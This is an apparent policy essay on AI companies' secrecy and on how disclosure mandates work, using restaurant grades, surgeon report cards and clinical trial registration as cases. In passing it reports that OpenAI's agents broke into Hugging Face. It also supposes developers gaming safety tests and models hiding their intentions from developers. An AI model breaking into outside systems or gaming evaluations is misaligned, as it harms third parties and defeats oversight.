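If security is the real reason, a company should publish harmless findings and withhold dangerous ones. Anthropic's record in cryptography fits this well. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks that affected no system in use. The company published more work on November 30, days before it announced the findings it was withholding, so it had evidently not decided to keep all its cryptography secret.

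Security explains secrecy about how companies build models much less well, because the secrecy has outlasted the danger. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, which beat GPT-4 on many reasoning tests, but it did not disclose GPT-4's size or training compute. By then neither figure could have given an attacker much that the released weights didn't. A security reason for withholding is easier to believe when the withholding ends once a patch arrives or safeguards are ready. The restriction on Mythos-class models had such a condition, but the December statement gave no date or condition for publishing the cryptographic details.

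Another sign of a company's motive is whether it shares the details with outsiders it has reason to trust. Anthropic gave Google, a direct competitor, early access to Mythos Preview. A company that cared only about staying ahead would be unlikely to do that, but Google is also an investor in Anthropic, and using a model doesn't reveal how to build it.

Evaluators have had trouble getting information about training. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes a risk assessment of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had to link each question clearly to the risk of models acting against their developers' wishes, so it couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. The companies could also redact what they shared. For months, only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence.

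This arrangement may protect trade secrets, but it makes unexpected dangers harder to find, because evaluators must already know what to ask about. An independent body could choose the evaluators, as *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed for staged releases. Evaluators would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report.

Companies also cite security to withhold facts that would be little use to an attacker. The discovery dates of the cryptographic weaknesses may be an example. Anthropic and OpenAI say they told the government promptly, but outsiders cannot check that without the dates. The companies may worry that the dates would show which generation of models could find the flaws, but the month each company reported them would reveal less.

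The best argument for secrecy is that a company can reverse it. If OpenAI was too cautious with GPT-2, the result was a nine-month delay, whereas nobody can recall a dangerous model's weights once they are public. A developer may also be unable to prove that a finding is dangerous without revealing the dangerous details. Cotra, who would like outsiders to see nearly all AI research, accepts that such openness would destroy valuable intellectual property and erase much of the United States' lead over China. The plan for radical openness that she discusses would still keep the weights secret.

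However, a company that decides alone what is too dangerous to publish can easily use that judgment to withhold whatever is embarrassing or profitable. Secrecy can also continue after it stops protecting anyone. The December statement itself warns that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so others may find the same weaknesses while most defenders still don't know about them.

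The companies could make their account easier to check without revealing the attacks. They could set a date for reviewing whether to keep their findings secret, and publish a hash of the findings in the meantime. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from it. Once the companies released the document, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that the text hadn't changed since the hash was published.

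## How a disclosure mandate is supposed to work, and where it fails

Companies have competitive, legal and security reasons to keep quiet, and a disclosure mandate requires them to disclose the items the law names anyway. For the mandate to change what a company does, the company has to file, and the filing has to be accurate. Someone able to judge the filing has to read it and have some way to act on it, and the company has to change in response. A mandate can fail at any of these steps. Even a company that does respond may change the wrong thing.

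### From filing to change

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the best-known account of how disclosure laws work. It uses the term "targeted transparency" for policies that compel companies or public bodies to reveal particular facts to achieve a particular goal. The US federal government adopted 133 such policies between 1996 and 2005, according to the book's count, as reported in *Sunlight Solution*, a review in The American Prospect. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung) says governments tend to use these policies where rules, taxes or subsidies are impractical, and cites a US law that requires restaurants to put calories on menus.

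Fung and colleagues, who ran the Transparency Policy Project at Harvard, describe an "action cycle" in which users of the information change their behaviour and the disclosing firms then change theirs to stay competitive. A diner who sees the calories in a muffin orders something else, and the café makes the muffin smaller. For the cycle to work, the information has to be part of a decision people are already making, such as what to order from a menu. Fung and colleagues studied eighteen policies and found that they often failed or backfired because the information was incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users. Firms also look for loopholes, so a rule that works at first may need regular revision.

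An invented example shows how quickly the losses add up. Suppose a law requires firms to report 100 safety problems. Firms report 60 of them, and 80% of those reports are accurate. A competent reader sees a quarter of the accurate reports, and half of those readings bring a response that changes what the firm does. Then

share of problems affected = 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6%.

| | Filed | Accurate | Competently read | Response | Problems affected |
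|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 80% | 25% | 50% | 6% |
| Every firm files | 100% | 80% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Three times the readership | 60% | 80% | 75% | 50% | 18% |

Readership matters more here only because it starts lower and has more room to rise. But a government can count filings much more easily than competent readings, so an agency may well spend its effort on the 60% filing rate.

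The multiplication also assumes that improving one step doesn't change the others, which is often false. If the available experts have time for only 15 reports, then raising the number of filings from 60 to 100 cuts the share they read from 25% to 15%, and the mandate still affects 6% of problems. More readers could make filings more accurate, because firms would expect someone to catch their errors. The firms that don't file may have the most to hide, in which case the 40 missing reports would be more useful, on average, than the 60 filed. The calculation also leaves out firms that fix a problem early to avoid having to report it.

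### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the best evidence that the whole cycle could work. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection grades in the window. Inspectors had long been visiting restaurants, so the main change was that customers could see the grades.

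In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie combined inspection results with sales-tax records and hospital admissions. They estimated that hygiene grade cards raised restaurants' inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, a restaurant with an A took in about 5% more than it would have with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%.

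The hospital result mattered most. Scores could have risen because kitchens got cleaner or because inspectors became more lenient, and Jin and Leslie used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens had improved. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world went on to adopt restaurant grading. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. Fung, Graham and Weil had also made Los Angeles their model case.

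Ho and his co-authors believed the finding at first. While designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades for Seattle and the surrounding county, they noticed that hospital admissions for food poisoning vary so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added records of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report by law.

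The longer data showed a huge salmonella outbreak across Southern California, which peaked around 1994. Investigators traced much of it to one egg ranch. Illness was already falling when Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades, and it was falling in neighbouring counties too. Orange County had no grades, yet its salmonella rate dropped by 41% in 1998, from 20.3 to 12.0 cases per 100,000 people. In Los Angeles the rate dropped by about 20%, from 20.0 to 16.1.

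Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, applying the original method to the rest of Southern California as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. The test produced an "effect" about as large as the one in Los Angeles. They also found that the statistical model wrongly assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. With Southern California as the comparison group, correcting this error changed the estimated effect on admissions from a fall of about 24% to a rise of 2%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

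Replying in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness fell in Los Angeles compared with California as a whole. They accepted that the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the supposed effect appeared across all of it in the first quarter of 1998. In that quarter, inspectors could have graded only some of the roughly 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles itself, so the outbreak is the better explanation.

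Ho and his co-authors didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so Los Angeles is still decent evidence that customers notice a simple grade and that restaurants try to get a better one. But without the hospital result, it is much harder to rule out that scores rose because inspectors became more lenient, and the Transparency Policy Project itself mentions grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) covers a more favourable study, which compared infections in the city with those in the rest of the state. Regional outbreaks could distort that comparison too.

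Where people see a grade also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes an experiment in San Francisco that put the city's existing hygiene scores on Yelp, a restaurant review site. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones, and adding a warning message for those restaurants cut intentions by another 9%. Restaurants that received a warning were also less likely to get a second one.

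### Report cards for heart surgeons

Many people read New York's report cards on heart surgery, and surgeons responded to them. In December 1990 the state began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries. It added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, the year Pennsylvania began publishing its own.

Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, because otherwise the surgeons who took the hardest cases would look the worst. But a surgeon who has examined a patient knows things that aren't in the state's database. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, point out that a surgeon can therefore improve a published score by turning away patients who are sicker than they look on paper. Weak surgeons have an extra reason to do this, because their lack of skill shows in hard cases.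 Even a good surgeon may fear that a few unlucky deaths will ruin a reputation, and the outcomes of very sick patients are the hardest to predict.

Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients. Eighty have a 2% risk of dying, and the other 20 have a 10% risk, but the database doesn't record their higher risk. On average, 3.6 patients die, a rate of 3.6%. If the surgeon instead refuses the 20 sicker patients, who have a 20% risk of dying without the operation, the published death rate falls to 2%, but expected deaths among the same 100 people rise to 5.6.

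This would look like an improvement in a study that followed only the patients who had surgery. Earlier research, which had credited New York's report cards with dramatic gains in quality, had that problem. Dranove and colleagues instead studied elderly Americans who had heart attacks, whether or not they then had surgery. Because a heart attack is an emergency, the report cards should have had little effect on which patients arrived at a hospital. The researchers measured how ill patients were by their hospital costs in the previous year, and compared New York and Pennsylvania with other states from 1987 to 1994.

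By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to patients elsewhere, while heart attack patients as a whole did not. The chance that a heart attack patient would have bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for the entire increase. In an earlier survey that the paper cites, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

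The report cards also did some good, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them. Overall, though, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did harm "at least in the short run". Their data end only two years after Pennsylvania's first report card, so any slower improvement in surgeons' skills would not show up.

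Publishing the scores seems to have driven both the good and the bad responses. Healthcare Economist's *Do Surgeons Strategically Select Patients to Improve Scores on Health Care Quality* (2012), a review of this and later work, concludes that report cards improve quality, and distort the choice of patients, only when the public can see them. An AI developer under pressure to publish good safety scores could similarly choose easier tests, or train the model on questions like the ones in the test.

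### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

No law can make a company disclose what it doesn't know. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyzes what happens when a firm can choose whether to pay for a test of its product's risks.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm that runs the test can publish a good result and withhold a bad one, because, as Dye showed, outsiders can't distinguish it from a firm that has nothing to report. Under a mandate, the firm has to publish either result, so the test is worth less to it, and some firms won't run it.

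Suppose a product's expected harm is equally likely to be 2 or 6, and a firm earns (10 − h)²/4 when buyers expect harm h. Polinsky and Shavell's model gives a formula of this kind when demand is linear. Under a mandate, buyers assume that a silent firm hasn't tested, so they expect the average harm, 4. If disclosure is voluntary and two-thirds of firms test, half of the silent firms haven't tested and the other half are hiding a harm of 6, so buyers expect a harm of 5 from a silent firm's product.

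| Firm's profit | Disclosure mandatory | Disclosure voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and finds low risk | 16 | 16 |
| Tests and finds high risk | 4 | 6.25 |
| Does not test | 9 | 6.25 |
| Average gain from testing, before its cost | 1 | 4.875 |

A test that costs 3 is worth running if disclosure is voluntary, but not under the mandate. One reason is that the firm can no longer hide a bad result. The other is that buyers now know a silent firm has no result to hide, so they stop holding its silence against it.

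Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, and they found no simple rule for telling which. A mandate gets bad test results to buyers and spares firms that haven't tested their products some undeserved suspicion. Voluntary disclosure leads firms to run more tests, and so to publish more good ones.

The argument depends on several conditions. The most important is that the government can't order firms to run the right tests. If it could, it should do that and require disclosure as well. Existing rules require only some of the right tests. American bicycle makers have to test their brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers have to test how well a mattress resists fire but not whether the smoke is toxic.

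The result also depends on the liability rule. It stays the same under negligence, because a firm that takes the required care in making the product doesn't pay for the harm. Under strict liability, the firm pays whether or not it was careful. Buyers who expect full compensation then don't need to know the risk, so mandating disclosure makes no difference. This reasoning is weaker for AI, because a developer might be unable to pay for a very large disaster.

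The model also assumes that the people at risk are the buyers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and it made no difference whether Hugging Face was an OpenAI customer. When the victims are outsiders, customers may not care much about a warning, and the social value of the information depends more on whether a regulator or a potential victim can use it. The model doesn't show how much testing would fall, either. Developers have commercial reasons to learn what their AI models can do, so a mandate probably wouldn't stop them from measuring coding ability. I worry more about tests whose only likely product is bad news, such as whether an AI model hides its intentions from its developer. Making firms list the tests they chose not to run would at least let outsiders see what is missing.

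### The general case against mandates

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider think that disclosure mandates normally fail. In *The Failure of Mandated Discourse* (2011), they find fault at every stage. Politics makes mandates too easy to pass, firms have little incentive to carry them out well, and the people who receive the information can't make good use of it. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Bubb's review of the book, *TMI?*, retells its example of an imaginary person who reads every disclosure encountered in an ordinary day. This person has to pause the morning television to read the small print in a commercial, and then gets bogged down in the labels at breakfast.

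A mandate can also take the place of a better response, because a legislature that has required a warning can say it has dealt with the problem while placing little burden on anyone. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) want policymakers to decide which problems need regulation and then look for a response that would help.

The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach and ignore many cases where disclosure seems to work. Bubb is milder, saying in his subtitle that the best design for disclosure "remains TBD". Doubts about Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades weaken the defenders' case, because the grades were one of their best examples. Ho and colleagues note that even Ben-Shahar and Schneider once treated the grades as a success for simplification. By 2014, however, Ben-Shahar and Schneider had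 begun to doubt the illness figures.

Their case is most convincing for ordinary consumers, who face hundreds of disclosures and have little time for any of them. It is weaker when a few specialists can read the disclosures on everyone's behalf. A 300-page system card can be useful even if almost nobody reads it, provided that someone competent does and other people listen to them. Ho makes a similar point in *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study of restaurant grading, about raw inspection data, which intermediaries can use to check how well a food-safety programme works and explain it to the public. However, disclosure laws usually don't provide money to pay these specialists.

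### The choices a lawmaker has to make

Two laws that both require "transparency" can work very differently, depending on six choices.

| Choice | Some options | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What firms disclose | results, methods, incidents, a list of tests | firms avoid tests that may bring bad news, or improve the score instead of the product |
| When | before release, at release, after an incident | readers find out too late to act |
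| In what format | free text, standard items, a single grade | readers can't compare firms, or a grade hides too much |
| To whom | the public, investors, an authority | nobody competent reads it, or the reader has no power to act |
| Who verifies it | nobody, an auditor the firm pays, a public inspector | filings are inaccurate or leave out what matters |
| What happens if it is missing or false | nothing, publicity, a fine, loss of the right to sell | firms find it cheaper not to file, or to file something empty |

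Improving one of these can make another worse. For instance, if reports are confidential, all the competent readers have to come from a single office. A grade that anyone can understand also gives firms something to aim for directly. Early deadlines help readers who want to influence a decision, which is one reason to register a clinical trial before it starts. But an AI developer that files well before a launch may still be changing the model.

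## What clinical trial registration achieved

Drug companies pay for many of the trials that decide whether they can sell their drugs, so they have much the same reason to hide a failed trial as an AI developer has to hide a failed safety test. Governments and medical journals have spent almost thirty years trying to stop companies from hiding failed trials, mainly by requiring trial registration and results reporting. Trial registration means entering a trial's plan in a public database, normally before the trial starts. Results reporting means posting a finished trial's results there, whether or not a journal publishes them.

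### The antidepressant trials that disappeared

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared what medical journals published about 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) files on the same trials. A company that wants FDA approval to sell a new drug has to submit the results of all its main trials, so these files are close to complete.

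| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as negative or questionable | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |
| All trials | 48 | 3 | 23 | 74 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have counted 48 successes out of 51 (94%), while the FDA counted 38 out of 74 (51%). The published results also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. On average, the drugs beat placebo by 0.41 standard deviations in the journals but by 0.31 in the FDA's files, about a quarter less. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the failed trials or editors had rejected them.

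Some missing results concerned harm. In 2004, GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children (Sim and Detmer, 2005, *Beyond Trial Registration*).

In an update with the same title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. They reported seven of the 15 negative trials (47%) accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six negative trials were never published, and the other two appeared only in a combined article that led with a favourable result from a different statistical method. The exaggeration in the journals fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved.

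The paper's list of trials also gives their registry numbers, so the 15 negative trials can be divided into those with a registry number and those without.

| Negative trials of the newer drugs | Reported accurately | Published as positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a registry number | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Without one | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Every trial with a registry number was published, though two were reported misleadingly. This suggests that registration helped, but five of the six unpublished trials tested the same drug, vilazodone, and may have run before registration was routine. Turner and colleagues think that new rules played a major part in the improvement, but accept that it might have happened anyway because lawsuits and their own earlier findings had drawn attention to antidepressants.

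### The rules, and who could refuse a sponsor something

In 1997 the US Congress passed a law that created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. The law required sponsors (the companies, universities and other bodies responsible for trials) to register trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases and to state in advance which outcomes they would measure to judge the treatment. The registry opened in 2000, but registrations lagged. Sim and Detmer noted in 2005 that sponsors did not register every trial, even where the law required it.

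Medical journal editors then did more than the law had to get trials registered. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members include the best-known medical journals, announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. The condition took effect in 2005, and registration rose by 73% in five months that year. The editors had no legal power, but they had leverage because researchers need publications and companies use them to persuade doctors.

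In 2007, Congress extended compulsory registration to more trials and required sponsors to post results within a year of the primary completion date, when the last patient has the final check for the trial's main outcome. Sponsors disagreed about which trials this covered, and the government didn't settle the question until a detailed rule took effect in 2017. The rule let the FDA fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each missing trial. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, a 2021 evaluation of a tracking tool, notes that a federal court extended the duty in February 2020 to trials conducted between 2007 and 2017.

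European Union rules also give sponsors 12 months to post results, and set a final deadline of 21 December 2016 for the backlog. A newer EU regulation has covered all ongoing drug trials since January 2025 and leaves penalties to the member states.

| Rule | Main duty | Who could refuse the sponsor something |
|---|---|---|
| US law of 1997 | register trials for serious diseases | nobody |
| Journal editors' condition of 2005 | register before the trial starts | journals, by declining to publish |
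| US law of 2007 and rule of 2017 | register, and post results within a year | public funders, by withholding grants |
| EU rules, final date 2016 | post results within a year | nobody, once the trial was over |

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and companies want approval far more than they want a journal article. That power is why the FDA's own files were complete enough for Turner and colleagues to use. But in practice a company doesn't lose approval because an old trial is missing from the public registry. To enforce public reporting, the FDA relies on warnings and the threat of fines. *FDA sends notices to more than 2200 sponsors* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, also lists the loss of government grants as a possible sanction, though that would have little effect on a company that pays for its own trials.

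Gatekeepers such as journals also have to check compliance. According to Turner and colleagues' update, many journals that claim to require advance registration still publish trials that were registered late or not at all. Still, requiring registration seems to be associated with better reporting. *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* reports that 34% of articles in journals that required registration had a main outcome that didn't match the registry, compared with 58% in other journals. But the sample was only 71 articles, and journals that require registration may be more careful in other ways.

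### How many sponsors complied

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) was the first thorough check of the 2017 rule. The Oxford researchers downloaded the whole registry of 316,342 trials in September 2019 and used the rule's criteria to find those that should have reported results by then.

| Results in the registry | Trials | Share |
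|---|---|---|
| Posted on time | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Posted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not posted | 1,523 | 36.2% |
| All trials due | 4,209 | 100% |

In all, 63.8% of the trials had reported results, on time or late. The median delay was 424 days, 59 more than the law allows, so many late sponsors weren't very late. Submissions rose steeply as the deadline approached, especially from companies, so the law evidently influenced sponsors even though nobody had paid a fine.

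Companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time that universities and other non-government sponsors had, after adjusting for differences between their trials. Sponsors with the most registered trials did far better than those with the fewest. The US government did worst, with 31.4% of the trials it sponsored reported on time. Late reporting looks more like disorganisation than concealment, since drug companies have staff to handle filing and small hospital departments often don't. But overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported, as one would expect if companies sometimes hide bad results.

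Compliance in Europe was similar. *Compliance with requirement to report results on the EU Clinical Trials Register* (Goldacre, DeVito and colleagues, 2018) found that results had been posted for 49.5% of the 7,274 trials whose results were due. Commercial sponsors had posted results for 68% of their trials, but universities and other non-commercial sponsors had done so for only 11%.

These studies measure whether results were reported, not their quality, although DeVito and colleagues cite earlier research that found registry results generally more complete than journal articles. The studies also include only trials that the law covers. The evaluation of thirty British universities found 1,468 finished trials with no results on ClinicalTrials.gov, of which only four fell under the American reporting law as its tracker then applied it.

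Trial results that are missing from a registry have sometimes been published elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers had registered 64% of them in advance and posted results in the registry for 46%. Within five years, 81% had results in the registry, an article or a conference presentation. Results from the other 19% would be hard for anyone to find, and results that take up to five years to appear can come too late for a doctor choosing a treatment.

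### Enforcement and public trackers

DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record of any enforcement under the 2017 rule. An FDA analyst told them that the agency wanted voluntary compliance and focused on higher-risk trials and repeat offenders.

The FDA has since become somewhat more active. It first sends the sponsor a private warning, called a pre-notice, and then a formal notice if the sponsor doesn't correct the problem. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* counted 232 pre-notices from 2013 to April 2026 and eight formal notices since 2021. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* enforcement list showed no fine for any of the eight. After the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the agency, it agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to commit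 to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

On March 30, 2026, the FDA (2026) sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. It said that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results in the registry. The figure was 36.2% in 2019, but the two counts use different methods, so the drop is weak evidence of progress. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blamed companies for suppressing unfavourable results. Judging by the 2019 data, universities and the government deserve at least as much blame.

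In its messages, the FDA again asked for voluntary compliance. In October it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). At this rate, a sponsor with an unreported trial has very little chance of receiving a formal notice, let alone a fine.

Outsiders have done some of the work instead. In 2018 the Oxford group opened a website that lists every overdue American trial by name, with its sponsor, days overdue and the fines the government could have imposed. The site, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* (Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science), was still receiving new data in November 2026. The group built a similar tool for Europe. *Institutional dashboards on clinical trial transparency for University Medical Centers* (2023) describes another tool, which shows how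 individual medical centres perform on seven registration and reporting practices.

These trackers make it easy to embarrass sponsors, but it isn't clear how many sponsors care about the embarrassment. The share of American trials reporting on time stopped rising in July 2018, within months of the tracker's launch, and stayed flat for more than a year. DeVito and colleagues think compliance will improve only when regulators routinely impose fines.

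### Did registration reduce false successes?

The most striking evidence that registration changed science, and not just paperwork, comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). Kaplan and Irvin studied 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all with funding from the US government's National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, the main measure of success. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did.

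None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all the later ones had. Kaplan and Irvin suggest that researchers could once measure many outcomes and present whichever came out best, whereas registration committed them to one primary outcome. They found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Those 12 might have looked like successes if the researchers could have chosen the primary outcome after seeing the results.

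The researchers also tested some rival explanations. The share of trials that compared drugs with placebos hardly changed, at 60% before 2000 and 64% after, so newer trials were not comparing drugs more often with effective treatments, which is a harder test. Unpublished failures before 2000 are also an unlikely explanation, because the institute's large trials are nearly always published.

Still, the study can't show that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. All the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so any other change around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help. The institute had also become much more involved in designing the trials.

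According to the paper's list, 18 of the 25 later trials started before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so researchers registered them there partway through. That could still have stopped researchers from changing the outcome once they saw the results, but it is a weaker constraint than registering before a trial starts, which is what people usually have in mind. Seventeen of those 18 trials found no benefit. Perhaps the protocols that the researchers had agreed with the institute already held them to their original outcomes.

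### When the published outcome differs from the registered one

Outcome switching means reporting measures of success other than those the trial had registered. It matters because a trial that measures many things will probably find something by luck. Suppose researchers test a worthless drug on 12 unrelated outcomes, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by accident. Then

chance of at least one false success = 1 − 0.975^12 ≈ 26%.

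If researchers can choose their main outcome after seeing the results, about a quarter of worthless drugs will appear to work. The figure is somewhat lower in practice because real outcomes tend to rise and fall together. Registering the primary outcome in advance brings it back to 2.5%, provided that somebody notices when the published outcome differs from the registered one.

*Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Mathieu et al., 2009) was among the first large studies to check whether trials published the primary outcomes they had registered. Of 323 trials published in 2008, only 147 (46%) had registered a clear primary outcome before the trial ended. Of those 147, 31% published a different primary outcome from the one registered. The researchers could judge the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 of them it favoured a statistically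 significant result.

Ten years later, registration had improved but outcome switching was no less common. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* (2019) examined 559 published trials and found that 389 (70%) had a clear primary outcome registered in time. A third of those 389 had changed it. The most common change was to omit the registered outcome or stop calling it primary. The two samples come from different journals, so small differences mean little, but nothing suggests a large fall in switching.

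Other studies found similar rates of mismatch between registered and published outcomes. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* (Jones, Keil and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 27 earlier studies and found a median rate of 31%. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* (2018) found mismatches in 26% of 413 trials. In another 13%, the registered outcome was too vague to compare with the published one. Registering a vague outcome lets researchers comply with a registration rule and still choose later what to report. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) found mismatches in 27% of 285 trials in gastroenterology and liver disease.

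Researchers may change a trial's outcomes for honest reasons, such as finding a better way to measure something or dropping an outcome because too few patients completed the test. In the studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, switching favoured significant results in about half the trials where this could be judged. Without the registry, nobody outside a trial would have known that its outcomes had changed.

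### COMPare and the journals

In 2015 a team at Oxford tried to correct misreported trials as they came out. Over six weeks, the team checked all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). They compared each article with the plan written before the trial started, or with the registry entry if they couldn't find a full protocol. All five journals were listed as supporters of CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that lets researchers change their planned outcomes if they disclose the change in the article.

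The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of five outcomes each without saying that these were new. The team found at least one undeclared discrepancy in 58 of the 67 trials and sent the journal a correction letter for each of those trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|
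| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* took 150 days on average to publish a letter. The *BMJ* published its two letters only as online comments, but it issued a formal correction to one trial.

Some editors disputed the whole approach. Editors at *Annals* wrote that planning outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship", and that the team treated any change as bad science. The team replied that it objected only to undeclared changes. The *New England Journal* denied that it had ever required authors to follow CONSORT, and said that any interested reader could compare an article with its protocol. They could, but each comparison took the team between one and seven hours. The journal's own editors also made a mistake in one, confusing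 a blood test in the fourth week of treatment with one four weeks after treatment ended.

The researchers who ran the trials were no more receptive. A companion paper, also called *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), found that 20 teams answered the 23 published letters, and that nearly all the answers contained inaccurate or problematic statements. One team pointed out that 13 authors and 44 collaborators had worked on its trial for almost a decade, but the COMPare team had found three different sets of planned outcomes for that trial, in two registries and a protocol. The COMPare team was judging replies to its own criticism, but it published the correspondence so that others could disagree.

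The figure of 58 trials out of 67 probably overstates the problem, because COMPare counted even a missing minor outcome as a discrepancy, without judging whether the omission affected the trial's conclusion. Thirteen trials (19%) left out a primary outcome altogether, which is more serious. The *New England Journal*, which published none of the letters, reported 96% of its trials' primary outcomes correctly, the best record of the five journals.

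COMPare shows that a gatekeeper's interest in enforcing disclosure can be limited. The journals had made registration normal by refusing to publish unregistered trials, which took little effort. Comparing every article with its trial's plan would have taken a lot of work, and by publishing COMPare's letters they would have admitted that their own checks had failed.

### What registration costs

Researchers have studied the benefits of trial registration far more than its drawbacks. Sponsors need staff to prepare the entries and keep them up to date, which is probably hardest for small organisations that run few trials. Rivals can also learn from the entries which treatment a company is testing, on whom and how it will judge success, sometimes years before the product is on sale.

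American law lets a company delay reporting a trial's results if it obtains a certificate that the FDA hasn't yet approved the product or the new use. DeVito and colleagues excluded 666 trials that had such certificates, about 14% of those otherwise past their deadline. ClinicalTrials.gov also doesn't disclose whether a trial is part of an application for a new drug, so outsiders sometimes can't tell whether the reporting law applies.

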